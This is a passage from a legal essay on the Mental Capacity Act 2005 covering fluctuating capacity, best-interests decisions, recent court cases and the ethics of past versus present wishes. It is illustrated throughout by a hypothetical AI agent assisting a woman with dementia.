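On a day when PWK was calm and could have decided for himself, his carers could still start by assuming that he could not. Lock argues that this reverses the presumption of capacity. He accepts that a person's underlying impairment may be long-term, but says the inability to decide must exist when the decision is made. He also reads section 5 as requiring carers to consider capacity afresh for each decision. Hedley's safeguard was that PWK's views should carry more weight when he was nearly able to decide. Lock finds this inadequate because, if PWK has capacity, the decision is his and nobody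 should be weighing his views.

Mrs Justice Lieven defended the longer view in 2023, in the case of a woman known as PG, who lost capacity when she became anxious. Lieven thought that an advance order would be "close to impossible for care workers to operate". She expected workers to reach different answers, depending partly on how much of an episode they had seen. PG would go unprotected while they decided, and would probably gain very little autonomy in return. This argument is supported by what happened to CDM when the ambulance left without her.

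Lock concedes much of the practical point. A person may stay calm, and so keep capacity, only because of restrictions that nobody can justify while she has capacity. He calls it "nonsensical" to make staff watch her walk into danger and step in only after she has lost control. He would instead have the High Court use its *inherent jurisdiction*, a power that judges developed outside the Act, to restrict some vulnerable people who do have capacity. That seems a serious drawback of keeping to the wording of the Act. He also reads Newton as opposing broad findings of incapacity, which is hard to reconcile with Newton's conclusion that CDM's diabetes care was a single, global decision.

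Lock has the better argument about the text, and Stephens's reference to a qualification fits it more easily than an unqualified finding of incapacity does. But the argument matters most for people whose good periods are long and easy to recognise. Stitch could seem capable when she was settled, though nobody could rely on that lasting. Mrs Pryce's good mornings are predictable, so taking the longer view would deny her several hours every day in which she could decide for herself.

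### Can the decision wait?

Because Mrs Pryce's capacity follows a predictable pattern, it is also easier to comply with section 4(3) of the Act. Before deciding what is in a person's best interests, a decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to have capacity for the matter at some time in the future and, if so, when. The Code advises delaying the decision until then if possible. This was of little use for CDM, whose good periods were rare and unpredictable. But if Mrs Pryce lacks capacity at eight in the evening, she will probably have it by ten o'clock the next day.

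Most of what she asks for at night can wait until she has capacity again, and then nobody has to decide for her. But the duty is only to consider whether and when that is likely to happen, and some decisions can't wait, such as calling a plumber when a pipe bursts at nine at night.

### Designing an agent for the evenings

Suppose Mrs Pryce sends the agent three messages one evening, asking it to pay £900 to a roofer who phoned at teatime, cancel Thursday's heart clinic appointment and order a taxi to the school. The agent's designer might have chosen authority that switches on and off as her capacity changes, a standing mandate, or deferral.

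**Authority that switches on and off** implements DN's order in software. While the agent believes Mrs Pryce has capacity, it treats her instructions as decisions. When it believes she has lost capacity, it instead follows a plan that she or her attorney has approved. One of Lieven's worries matters less here, because the same agent receives every message, whereas care workers change during an episode.

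But the agent has to notice the change. DN's carers could watch him, while the agent may have only a typed sentence to go on. Stitch had learned to use words such as "vulnerability" and "risk", and Cobb thought this probably misled listeners about how much she understood. A fluent message at nine at night could mislead an agent in the same way. Switching at fixed times would be simpler, but it would mean ignoring the user on a clear evening and trusting her on a bad morning.

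The agent could test her every evening, but deciding whether to test someone can itself raise a legal question. In *A Local Authority v AC* (2026), relatives of a young woman with a learning disability faced charges of forcing her to marry, and the defence wanted an expert to assess her capacity. Hayden held that taking part in the assessment was itself a decision about her welfare, and that if she lacked capacity to make it, the Court of Protection had to decide whether it was in her best interests. In its September 2026 report, 39 Essex Chambers urges readers to confine this ruling to its unusual facts, because otherwise every assessment might need another one before it. The barristers argue that the assessor ordinarily decides whether to assess someone, and the person either engages or doesn't. Mrs Pryce may well refuse to be tested every evening before her agent will book a taxi.

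**A standing mandate** avoids the need to test her capacity every evening. On a clear morning she tells the agent to pay her usual bills, book taxis to five named places, spend up to £80 a week on groceries and check anything else with her daughter. She gives the mandate only once, so someone can assess her capacity to give it once, at a time of day when she is thinking clearly. The agent would then stop the £900 payment that evening without anyone having to decide how confused she was.

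The mandate still applies at ten in the morning, when she can decide for herself. If she wants to buy a £120 coat then and the agent sends her to her daughter, she loses a decision she could have made, which is Lock's objection on a smaller scale. The mandate also goes out of date. Hedley's condition that decisions must stay open to change suggests that she should be able to revise it on any clear morning, and that it should expire unless she renews it. Even then, depending on the law of agency, it may not give the agent any legal authority once she lacks capacity.

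**Deferral** means holding her evening requests until the morning. It follows section 4(3) most closely, and it lets her consider the roofer's £900 at ten. But an offer may expire overnight, or a clinic may give its last appointment to someone else. Her clear periods will also probably get shorter, just as Hedley expected X to lack capacity more and more often. If she eventually has no clear mornings left, the agent will be refusing her requests while telling her that they are waiting.

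Deferral can also become a way of judging her choices. An agent that delays only the requests it considers foolish is using the outcome approach. The rule for deferring should depend on how much money is involved and whether she could undo the action, and it should apply equally to requests her daughter would like.

On an evening when she has capacity, a delay overrides a valid decision. She can reduce this problem by agreeing to the rule beforehand, much as 39 Essex Chambers hoped that AW would help to write her own crisis plan. But the agreement would not bind her, so she could still drop the rule at eight o'clock if she had capacity then.

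The best arrangement for Mrs Pryce is probably to give the agent a narrow mandate for routine things and defer other decisions, with a person on call for anything urgent. Authority that switches on and off suits someone like DN better, as long as a person who can see him decides when to switch it.

### Instructions from the confused hours

The agent should keep a record of what she asks for in her evening messages and when, and raise it in the morning, rather than carry out the messages automatically or delete them. The presumption of capacity still applies in the evening, and being confused about the school does not prove that she is confused about the roofer.

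She usually says yes when the agent asks her to approve something, so asking "Shall I pay the roofer now?" would probably turn a confused request into an approved one. The agent could instead ask what the payment is for and whether she has seen any work done. If she explains it and still wants to pay, she has made a new decision at a time when she can make it. If she doesn't recognise the roofer's name, the agent should not pay him. The taxi to the school needs no approval the next morning, but if she asks for it every evening, whoever later makes decisions for her should know.

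Cancellations are harder. Obeying every instruction to stop something and delaying every instruction to start something would keep her options open in only one direction, which was Fovargue's complaint about R's order. If the agent cancels her heart clinic appointment at eight, the slot may be gone by ten the next morning, but if it waits overnight, she can still cancel after breakfast.

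## What must a decision-maker do to work out a person's best interests?

Suppose Mrs Pryce no longer has lucid mornings, and her daughter manages her money under the lasting power of attorney. The choir Mrs Pryce has sung in for thirty years charges £240 for the coming year. She has missed seven of the last ten rehearsals. The agent, which looks for unused subscriptions, recommends cancelling her choir membership.

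Her daughter may not simply accept the recommendation or choose what she would want for herself. She must first work through the checklist in section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, as a care worker, a surgeon or a judge would have to. An auditor could check some of the steps afterwards from a written record, but others depend on judgment that leaves little trace.

| Step in section 4 | What a record can show | What needs judgment |
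|---|---|---|
| Not deciding merely on age, appearance, condition or behaviour | The stated reasons; any rule that uses age or diagnosis | Whether those were the real reasons |
| Considering all the relevant circumstances | Bills, appointments, earlier decisions | Which of them matter, and why |
| Considering whether and when capacity may return | Good and bad hours; the deadline | Whether waiting would do more good than harm |
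| Helping the person take part | When and how someone asked her | Whether she had a real chance to influence the decision |
| Not being motivated by a desire for the person's death (life-sustaining treatment only) | Very little | The decision-maker's motive |
| Considering wishes, feelings, beliefs and values | Letters, past choices, what she says now | What they imply for this decision |
| Consulting other people | Names, dates and answers | Whom it is appropriate to ask, and how much they know |

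### From the missed rehearsals to her wishes

The bar on assumptions is similar to the one in the capacity test. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give the example of a doctor who assumes that a physically disabled patient will have a poor quality of life and so should not be treated. The word "merely" allows a decision-maker to consider a diagnosis when it is relevant to the decision. Mrs Pryce's dementia is relevant to whether she can learn a new piece, but her daughter may not assume that people with dementia get nothing out of a choir.

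If a developer capped the spending of every user with dementia at £50 a week, an auditor could find that rule by reading the settings. A tendency the model learned from its training data, such as treating older users' hobbies as dispensable, would be harder to find. The auditor would have to run the same request for users of different ages and compare the results.

The relevant circumstances are those that the decision-maker knows about and could reasonably regard as relevant. According to the notes, this limit exists because nobody can be aware of everything. The limit works better for her daughter than for an agent with fifteen years of email. The wording doesn't make clear whether the agent is "aware" of a message from 2014 that it could find in a second but has never looked for. A sensible rule might be that the agent should search further back for more important decisions.

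The agent has a record of the seven absences but not of the reasons for them. Mrs Pryce's daughter asks the taxi firm and learns that on five of those evenings the driver came, rang the bell and left. Mrs Pryce had probably not heard him. The attendance figures are accurate but poor evidence that she has lost interest in singing.

The duty to consider whether capacity will return does not help much here, because the fee is due next week and Mrs Pryce is unlikely to improve. But a likely recovery may affect even a decision that cannot wait. If her only problem had been delirium from an infection, her daughter would have had a good reason to keep her place open.

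The decision-maker must also permit and encourage Mrs Pryce to take part as fully as is reasonably practicable. In its textbook, Legal Action Group, a legal charity and publisher, separates this from the earlier duty to help a person make her own decision. Once that help has failed, someone else makes the decision, but she still has a part in it. Her daughter could ask her in the kitchen whether she wants to renew, but would probably learn more by taking her to a rehearsal and watching. An agent can put the question on a screen and log the answer, but this satisfies the duty to permit more easily than the duty to encourage. In *Quality statement 4* of its standard, NICE, which issues guidance to health and care services in England, expects employers to give staff the skills and resources to establish a person's wishes, feelings, values and beliefs.

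Her daughter has to consider all of these as far as she can reasonably find them out, along with anything else Mrs Pryce would be likely to take into account if she could decide. Under the Act, relevant statements that Mrs Pryce wrote while she had capacity deserve particular attention. Section 4 does not make Mrs Pryce's wishes decisive, and how far they should prevail is the most disputed part of the checklist.

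A decision-maker considering life-sustaining treatment must not be motivated by a wish for the person to die. According to the Act's explanatory notes, this does not oblige doctors to continue treatment that is not in the patient's best interests. Two doctors could therefore withdraw the same treatment and record the same reasons, yet one could be in breach because they wanted the patient to die.

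### Whom to consult, and about what

The decision-maker must take into account the views of anyone the person has named as someone to consult, anyone caring for her or interested in her welfare, and any attorney or deputy. The duty applies where it is "practicable and appropriate" to consult them.

The people consulted are mainly sources of information about the person. Under section 4(7), the decision-maker seeks their views on what would be in her best interests and, in particular, on her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The alto who has stood next to Mrs Pryce for ten years knows whether she still sings or just holds the score. Her son, who has never been to a concert, may have strong opinions about the £240. Both are entitled to be heard, but section 4 does not let the people consulted decide the matter by vote.

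The explanatory notes suggest that a decision-maker need not consult anyone about whether a person should watch television, and that an emergency may leave no time to consult. Significant decisions that are not urgent call for consultation, and so does a series of minor decisions that together become significant. That last category is especially relevant to AI agents. If the agent cancels Mrs Pryce's choir on Monday, her newspaper on Tuesday and her window cleaner on Thursday, it saves her a little money each time, but by the end of the month it has also removed most of the people she used to see. Adding up her payments would not reveal this, so the agent would also need to track what she is losing.

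A busy nurse may not have time to ring five relatives, but an agent can write to all five in a second, so the limit on an agent's consultation will usually be whether it is appropriate. For example, Mrs Pryce may not have told the choir that she has Alzheimer's, and an email asking the treasurer about her ability to take part would reveal her diagnosis to him.

### How to combine the answers

Her daughter now has a list of considerations that point in different directions. Under the explanatory notes, the decision-maker must balance all the factors in section 4, and none carries more weight or priority than another. This means no factor automatically outweighs the others, though one may count for more in a particular case. Legal Action Group cites a 2009 ruling, *ITW v Z*, in which Mr Justice Munby said that the weight of each factor depends on the individual. A factor that barely matters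 for one person may be of "magnetic importance" for another, and can even settle the decision.

The usual method for setting out the factors is a balance sheet, which predates the Act. Lord Justice Thorpe told judges to use one in *Re A* (2000), a case about whether doctors could sterilise a man with Down's syndrome. The judge lists the proposal's certain benefits on one side and its certain drawbacks on the other, then adds the possible gains and losses with an estimate of how likely each one is. The judge should approve the proposal only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks by a relatively significant margin.

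The choir will certainly cost her the £240 and the taxi fares, and she may come home upset, as she did once in the spring when she lost her place in the music. The benefits certainly include an evening of company and songs she still knows by heart, and she may also keep her friends for longer. Listing the considerations this way makes it easier for a brother, a solicitor or a judge to check them and notice if one is missing.

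The rows of a balance sheet are not comparable. Lord Justice McFarlane warned in a 2015 family case, *Re F*, that a table can lose the weight of each factor, like a map without contours. He thought a balance sheet could serve as an aide-memoire in reaching a judgment but could not replace it. Legal Action Group similarly worries that the exercise turns into dry accountancy and leaves out whatever is personal.

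Both warnings apply strongly to software. A developer could easily have the agent score each row from one to ten, multiply by a probability and add up the results. The total would look precise, but it would depend on whether thirty years of singing scored a six or a nine, and the Act doesn't supply that number. A human judge has the same problem, but must address it in written reasons that an appeal court can criticise. An agent would do better to list the considerations, with its evidence for each, and leave the weighing to Mrs Pryce's daughter.

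### Only the options on offer

Mrs Pryce's daughter would like the choir to provide someone to sit with her mother, but the treasurer says there is nobody. The daughter can ask again or offer to pay for a companion, but she cannot list a volunteer as an option on the balance sheet if there isn't one.

*N v ACCG* established this limit in much harder circumstances. MN, a severely disabled young man, lived in a care home. His parents wanted him to visit their house, but the NHS body paying for his care refused to fund the extra trained carers the visits would have needed. His mother also wanted to help with his intimate care, but staff were concerned because the parents had declined training in how to move him safely.

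The parents' lawyers argued that the court should decide what was best for MN before considering funding. Otherwise, they said, a public body could end the inquiry at the start by refusing to fund anything except its own plan. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2017. Lady Hale reasoned that the court decides in the person's place, and that MN could not have made the NHS pay for extra carers even with full capacity, so home visits were not among the "available options". His family could challenge the refusal of funding separately, but on narrower legal grounds.

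The parents' objection has force, since whoever controls the list of options has a good deal of control over the result. Lady Hale answered that the Act was meant to put people without capacity in the same position as everyone else, who also have to live with what public bodies will fund. She also quoted an earlier ruling that a court may be creative in suggesting options the parties have not put forward, as long as those options exist. Mrs Pryce's daughter finds a new option in a similar way when she asks whether she can pay for one term instead of a year, and the treasurer agrees.

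An agent may be worse at this than she is. If it can only press "renew" or "cancel" on a website, it will treat those as the only options, even though a phone call would have produced a third.

### Is a clinical decision a best-interests decision?

Doctors sometimes conclude that a treatment is clinically inappropriate and stop offering it. In *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier* (2026), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the checklist then has nothing to decide because only available options count.

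Mr Barnor had a stroke in April 2025 and then several more, which left him with extensive and irreversible brain damage. He never regained consciousness, although his family believed they had seen signs of improvement. He needed dialysis twice a week. On 30 January 2026 his dialysis line became blocked. His doctors fitted a temporary one, decided he was not suitable for long-term dialysis, and told the family on 6 February. The hospital trust called the decision a clinical one and expected him to die within days. One of his daughters, Lesley Townsend, asked the Court of Protection for permission to bring a case. Mrs Justice Theis refused because the doctors were no longer offering dialysis, so the court had no option to consider.

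The Court of Appeal overturned her decision. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* quotes Lord Justice Baker's ruling that any decision about the care and treatment of an adult without capacity must be in that person's best interests, with "no carve out for 'clinical decisions'". Doctors may withdraw life-sustaining treatment without going to court if everyone, including the family, agrees. If a disagreement persists, the NHS body that commissions the patient's care must apply to the court, and the hospital may not pre-empt the case by stopping treatment. Mr Barnor died on the morning of 27 February, the day the Court of Protection was due to consider his best interests.

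Baker also accepted that a court can never compel doctors to give treatment they consider clinically inappropriate. He expected judges to agree with the doctors quickly in many such cases, perhaps most. The rule is awkward because a judge could apparently find that dialysis was in a patient's best interests but have no power to make anyone provide it.

The ruling drew criticism at once. Mental Capacity Law and Policy points out that Baker's words, taken literally, would cover a decision about whether to fund a cancer drug, which is hard to reconcile with *N v ACCG*. Capsticks' *Clinical decisions versus best interests*, a law firm's commentary, argues that the judgment appears to conflate clinical discretion with best interests and may send more disputes to court. Green Templeton College's *Decision making about life sustaining treatment for patients with severe brain injury* (2026), which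 reports on an Oxford workshop held in the month of the ruling, mentions an "explosion of interest" among doctors and lawyers. Baker acknowledged that professionals had grave concerns about the procedure and the resources it consumes. He suggested that a revised Code might change the approach. Mental Capacity Law and Policy doubts this because a Code can reflect the law but not create it.

MN's parents wanted something that nobody had agreed to provide, whereas Mr Barnor was already receiving dialysis when his doctors decided to stop it. This difference may help to reconcile the two cases, since it seems reasonable to demand more scrutiny before withdrawing life-sustaining treatment than before declining to fund a new service. But Baker did not limit his remarks to withdrawing treatment, and Mr Barnor could not have continued on long-term dialysis without a new line.

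The Supreme Court will consider whether the NHS must apply to court when doctors are not offering a treatment because they think it clinically inappropriate. It gave the trust permission to appeal on 29 June 2026 and will hear the case on 12 and 13 January 2027 (UK Supreme Court, *Townsend (Respondent) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Appellant)*, 2026). Mrs Townsend has a linked appeal against the Court of Appeal's refusal to make an interim order while the patient was still alive (UK Supreme Court, *Townsend (Appellant) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Respondent)*, 2026). Until the justices rule, hospitals have to follow Baker.

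His basic point is harder to dispute outside medicine. Cancelling the choir fee is a decision about how Mrs Pryce spends her Thursday evenings, even if the agent's developer classes the fee as "subscription management".

### When the less restrictive option loses

The last of the Act's five principles, in section 1(6), requires the decision-maker only to consider the less restrictive option, which they may reject for two reasons.

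A less restrictive option may not achieve the purpose as effectively. Suppose Mrs Pryce has begun sending money to people who ring her up. The agent could let each payment go and alert her daughter, or it could hold payments to anyone new until her daughter has looked at them. The alert restricts Mrs Pryce less, but if her daughter is in a meeting for an hour, the money will have gone before she reads the alert.

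The less restrictive option can also be the wrong choice even when it works. Mrs Pryce's daughter could join every call from an unknown number, which would let Mrs Pryce go on talking to whoever rings, or the agent could block unknown numbers. Either would stop the fraud. But Mrs Pryce hates having her daughter listen in, and after the last two calls they did not speak for days. If she hardly notices the blocked calls, blocking them may be in her best interests although it restricts her more.

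An agent that always chose the least restrictive option would get this second case wrong. It would be equally wrong not to rank the options by restrictiveness, because her daughter has to know that the less restrictive option exists before she can explain why she rejected it.

### How sure does the decision-maker have to be?

Mrs Pryce's daughter pays for one term and has the agent ask the taxi driver to phone when he arrives. Her brother thinks it is a waste of money. If a judge later agreed with him, would she have broken the law?

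Under section 4(9) she complies if she has taken the required steps and "reasonably believes" that her decision is in her mother's best interests. The explanatory notes describe reasonable belief as an objective test, so she needs reasonable grounds for her belief, however sincere it is. Legal Action Group adds that in many situations more than one belief can be reasonable, and that a decision-maker does not become liable just because a court later takes a different view. Her brother's view may be as reasonable as hers. A judge making the decision must be satisfied that it really is in the person's best interests, rather than just reasonably believe that it is.

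Section 4(9) requires a decision-maker both to take the checklist steps and to reasonably believe that the decision is in the person's best interests. If her daughter had accepted the agent's first recommendation without reading it, she might have had good evidence that the agent is usually right about subscriptions, but she would not have complied, because she would have skipped the steps. She can let the agent gather the attendance record, the bank balance and the choir's answers, but she has to consider them herself.

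### How well do people follow the checklist?

The best early evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' *Making Best Interests Decisions* (2012), the first large national study of professional practice under the Act, which the Department of Health funded. The researchers surveyed 385 people online and 68 by telephone in four contrasting areas. They then followed up 25 cases in face-to-face interviews, and in 12 of these they heard from different perspectives.

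*Best interests decisions* (2013), a paper on the interviews and the telephone survey, concludes that the Act gave practitioners a structure and that they generally followed its five principles. Val Williams, who led the study, told the University of Bristol that the ideas could seem straightforward on paper but were often hard to put into practice. But the study relied mainly on professionals' accounts of their own work, and people who ignore the checklist are probably less likely to volunteer for an interview about it.

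Two years later a House of Lords committee reviewed almost 2,000 pages of written and oral evidence and reached a much harsher conclusion. In Hansard's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2015), its chair, Lord Hardie, restated its findings that professionals were not making best-interests decisions as Parliament had envisaged, that they confused best interests with clinical judgment, and that good practice was the exception. The committee blamed the implementation more than the Act. Its specialist adviser, Bartlett, makes the same point in the title of *Good Act, Poor Implementation* (2014), and identifies the call for an independent oversight body as one of the committee's two key recommendations.

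These findings conflict less than they seem to. Williams and colleagues mostly heard from practitioners who knew they were making a best-interests decision, while a parliamentary inquiry also hears about cases in which nobody realised there was one to make. But the people who send evidence to Parliament are not a representative sample either, and neither source shows how often decision-makers comply.

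Nobody seems to have produced one since. The National Mental Capacity Forum's *Annual Report 2023-2025* (2026), from a body that promotes the Act, admits that "we are still not where we want to be". It also reports that applications to authorise depriving someone of their liberty in a hospital or care home rose from under 20,000 a year to over 350,000 in about a decade. That rise mainly reflects a broad definition of detention that the Supreme Court adopted in 2014, and it reveals little about section 4. In the same report, the legal scholar Lucy Series criticises official data for showing poorly whom the Act is applied to. The report's case studies fill some of the gap, but the Forum's chair, Margaret Flynn, calls them an incomplete mosaic.

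### A phone call that nobody made

RW was 72 and had advanced dementia, a brain injury and no family. In 2020 he had appointed a solicitor, Ms Evans, as his attorney for money and welfare. He went into hospital after a seizure on 24 December 2025, and five days later the hospital recorded that he had an attorney and that staff should contact her.

The Court of Protection's *Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board v RW & Anor* (2026) sets out what happened next. By 8 January RW was not eating or taking his medication, and he had pulled out a feeding tube. The doctors thought that replacing it would do more harm than good and moved him to comfort care. Nobody asked Ms Evans, who found out on 12 January when the care home rang her. By her account, she spent much of the next day at the hospital trying to get staff to accept that she held the power of attorney. She went to court on 14 January.

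Once the hospital met with her, everyone agreed that RW would return to the care home and that staff there would send him back to hospital only for something like a broken bone or pain they could not control. He went home on 23 January and died four days later in his own room, with carers who knew him.

Ms Evans's barrister argued that consulting her earlier would have made a difference, because people who knew RW could have told the doctors that he needed a slow, patient approach to food. His refusal to eat on a busy ward, the barrister argued, did not show that he could no longer eat. Theis, who also judged this case, made no finding on this argument and left the circumstances of RW's death to the coroner. But the health board accepted that it had acted unlawfully by failing to comply with the Act, and Theis found that RW's care had changed only because Ms Evans went to court.

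In welfare cases each side normally pays its own costs, but Theis ordered the health board to pay Ms Evans's. The judge refused to award them on the more generous "indemnity" basis because the board had accepted responsibility early.

39 Essex Chambers comments that failures to apply the Act are not uncommon, and that this case was unusual because the attorney was an extremely experienced solicitor. Most relatives do not know a barrister they can instruct the same afternoon. Kitzinger (2026), in *Consultation with Health and Welfare Attorneys/Deputies*, describes watching a remarkably similar case a few years earlier, in which a London hospital trust had not consulted a patient's son and daughter about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment.

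The hospital had the attorney's name in its notes from 29 December but did not consult her for two weeks. A simple program could have prevented this if it had blocked a switch to comfort care until somebody had logged a call to her. Consultation is the easiest step in section 4 to check from a record.

As evidence of RW's wishes, one of the doctors relied on a planning note from the care home, dated June 2025. According to the note, RW had said, when he could still communicate, that he did not want resuscitation and wished to stay in the home. Ms Evans had never seen the note, and told the court that by that date he could not have expressed anything so complex. The care home later confirmed that it had prepared the note itself for an annual review. The doctor's statement left out the note's last sentence, in which the home said it would contact RW's solicitor about any advance decisions.

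An agent searching the file for RW's wishes would have found that note and might have reported it as his own words. AI can also introduce errors. 39 Essex Chambers cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which a social worker described a transcription tool that had recorded suicidal thoughts the client never mentioned. A program that checked only whether the box for wishes and feelings was filled in would have accepted both records. The chambers' barristers regard any use of AI to complete a best-interests assessment, even with a human involved, as "profoundly problematic".

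## How much weight do past and present wishes carry?

Suppose that when Mrs Pryce set up the agent, before her diagnosis, she left it a note: "Keep me in the choir, however bad I get." She now goes to most of the rehearsals her daughter paid for. Then one Thursday she pushes her coat away when the taxi comes, and the following week she cries until the driver leaves. The fee for the next term is due.

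Section 4(6) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, part of the best-interests checklist, covers a person's past and present wishes and feelings, as well as their beliefs and values. It therefore requires her daughter to consider both the note and the tears.

The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* say that a written statement is likely to carry particular weight if it is well thought out. Mrs Pryce typed hers in a minute while setting up her taxi bookings. The notes also give examples of other factors that a person would be likely to consider, namely emotional bonds and family obligations, which often affect how people spend their money or where they live.

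Like the rest of the checklist, section 4(6) has no ranking, so neither the past nor the present automatically wins.

### How this differs from substituted judgment

*Substituted judgment* means deciding as the person would have decided if they had capacity. According to the explanatory notes, the best-interests test is instead an objective test of what would be best for the person.

Under substituted judgment, the daughter would only have to work out what her mother would have chosen. Her mother's tears would matter only as evidence of that choice, or because her mother's earlier self would have taken them into account. Under section 4, the tears matter in themselves because they express her mother's present feelings.

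The best-interests test and substituted judgment still overlap. Under the Act, the daughter has to ask what would influence her mother if her mother had capacity. A substituted judgment answers the same question, but the Act makes the answer one consideration among several.

### From Munby's list to the patient's point of view

The first influential guidance on weighing wishes came in 2009, in *In re M; ITW v Z and Others (Statutory Will)*, a dispute about the will the court should make for a woman who could no longer make her own. Mr Justice Munby said a person's wishes would always be a significant factor, and he listed what affects their weight. Wishes count for more if the person is close to having capacity, and if she expresses them strongly and consistently. The court should consider how knowing it had overruled her would affect her. It should also ask how far her wishes are rational,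 sensible and practicable and, crucially in his view, how far it can accommodate them within its overall assessment of her best interests.

Most of this is reasonable, and Mrs Pryce's daughter could use it. But giving less weight to wishes that aren't "sensible" brings back some of the outcome approach that Parliament rejected as a test of capacity. The last item is also nearly circular, since the wishes are supposed to help determine Mrs Pryce's best interests.

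The Supreme Court first considered the checklist in *Aintree v James* (2013). David James, a musician in his sixties, had been in hospital for months with infections, a stroke and organ failure, and the hospital wanted permission to withhold some treatments if he got worse. In the Court of Appeal, one judge had assessed the patient's wishes objectively, by what a reasonable patient would think. Lady Hale disagreed. She said the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, and that his own wishes, feelings, beliefs and values are part of what makes a choice right for him as an individual. She added that his wishes don't always prevail, just as a patient with capacity can't always have what he wants, and that his past views may have changed under the strain of his illness.

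In *Wye Valley v B* (2015), the court had to decide whether surgeons should amputate a man's infected foot against his will. Mr B was 73, had a long-standing mental illness, and would die within days without the operation. He refused it, saying he was not afraid of dying because angels had told him he was going to heaven. The hospital trust argued that the views of someone without capacity carry less weight in principle. Mr Justice Peter Jackson, who went to the hospital to meet Mr B, rejected this. He said that a finding of incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights, and that there is no theoretical limit to how much or how little weight the person's wishes may then have. He called Mr B's beliefs part of who he was, and ruled that doctors should not operate against his will.

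A year later, *Briggs v Briggs* did the same for past values. Paul Briggs, a police officer, had been in a minimally conscious state since a road accident. He had made no advance decision that would bind his doctors, and he could not say what he wanted. His wife and others who knew him described how he had lived and what he had said about such injuries. Mr Justice Charles was satisfied that Briggs would have refused to be kept alive. He held that if a court can establish with enough certainty what the person would have decided on such a personal matter, that decision should generally prevail over the strong presumption in favour of preserving life. This comes very close to substituted judgment, although formally it remains a best-interests decision.

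Judges have clearly given more weight to the person's own view since 2009. But Mrs Pryce's daughter couldn't decide what to do from either man's case, because neither involved a conflict between past and present wishes. Mr B's refusal fitted the independent life he had led, and nobody could establish Mr Briggs's present wishes.

The newer cases have not replaced Munby's. Judge Owens relied on both *ITW v Z* and *Aintree* in the Court of Protection's *Oxfordshire County Council v P* (2026), about a young woman with a learning disability who had moved from her grandmother's home into supported living. The grandmother said that P consistently wanted to come back. P had said so many times, but she had also said she wanted to live with her parents or her advocate. When P's answers were muddled, the grandmother thought she could tell which ones meant yes. Owens suspected that the grandmother's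 love had influenced this interpretation. A person's values can sometimes be clearer than her wishes. Owens declined to treat P's stated wish as a factor of magnetic importance, but she did find that P would place a high value on the bond with her grandmother.

### The reform that Parliament left out

In a 2015 consultation paper, the Law Commission proposed that decision-makers should start by assuming that the person's wishes and feelings are decisive. Its final report, *Mental Capacity and Deprivation of Liberty* (2017), was more cautious and recommended amending section 4 so that decision-makers must find out those wishes and feelings and give them "particular weight". For some serious decisions, such as moving someone into long-term care, professionals would also have had to write down why they were overriding the person's wishes.

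Parliament amended the Act in 2019, mainly to create a new scheme for authorising deprivations of liberty, but left out the Commission's proposed change to section 4. The new scheme had not come into force by April 2026. Critics who measure the Act against the "will and preferences" standard in the UN disability convention want more than the Commission proposed.

The amendment would have helped Mr B, who had to depend on getting a judge who thought as Jackson did. It would have helped Mrs Pryce less, because her note and her tears both express wishes, and if both get particular weight, her daughter still has to choose between them.

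### When the earlier self and the present self disagree

Philosophers have argued about this conflict since the legal theorist Ronald Dworkin published *Life's Dominion* in 1993. His example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She kept painting the same picture and loved her peanut butter sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. He thought doctors should respect it, even if she was now happy.

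Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interests. *Experiential* interests are in things people enjoy while they have them, such as a sandwich. *Critical* interests are in what they believe makes their life as a whole a good one, such as raising children well or never depending on others. Dworkin holds that respecting autonomy means letting people shape their lives according to their critical interests. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, so she cannot form new convictions about it or revise her old ones. But in his view those convictions still count, because how a life ends affects how good it was overall. He therefore gives authority to the decision Margo made when she signed the document, even if she now wants something else.

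Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people have a settled view of their life as a whole, since many take it a day at a time. She also doubts that the healthy Margo knew enough to decide. People with capacity can change their minds when an illness proves more bearable than they feared, but the document would bind Margo to what she decided beforehand. And if dementia changes someone's memory and character deeply enough, it becomes less clear that the earlier person has any right to decide for the later one. Dresser thinks the person who can be hurt or pleased now should come first.

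In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes a different step. She accepts that values matter more than passing enjoyment, but denies that people with Alzheimer's soon lose the ability to value things. A person can think something worthwhile, and feel proud or ashamed about it, without being able to survey her whole life. One of her examples is a retired academic with dementia who took part in a researcher's project because he thought it was real scientific work, and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. He still valued such projects even though he could no longer have organised one, and other people could help him act on that value. Jaworska would follow a patient's earlier values only once the patient can no longer value things.

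Dworkin's argument seems strongest for someone like Mr Briggs, who had no present wishes to override. It is hard to accept for a woman crying at her own front door. A note about wanting to sing is also very different from a considered refusal of treatment, the only kind of earlier decision that Parliament made binding.

Under Jaworska's approach, the daughter would try to find out whether Mrs Pryce has lost interest in singing, or cares about it as much as ever and is ashamed of losing her place in front of people who remember how well she used to sing. In the second case, the note and the tears express the same value, and she might be glad to sing somewhere else.

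### Consent without capacity

On 2 June 2026 the Supreme Court gave present wishes a new role in a different area of law, deprivation of liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from being deprived of their liberty without a lawful procedure and access to a court. A person is deprived of their liberty only if they are confined, they have not validly consented to the confinement, and the state bears some responsibility for it.

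In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the court had held that a person is confined if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lawyers called this the "acid test" and took the ruling to mean that a person who lacks capacity to decide where to live cannot validly consent to living there. Someone happy in an ordinary house could therefore count as deprived of their liberty, and would get independent assessments and a right to challenge the arrangements.

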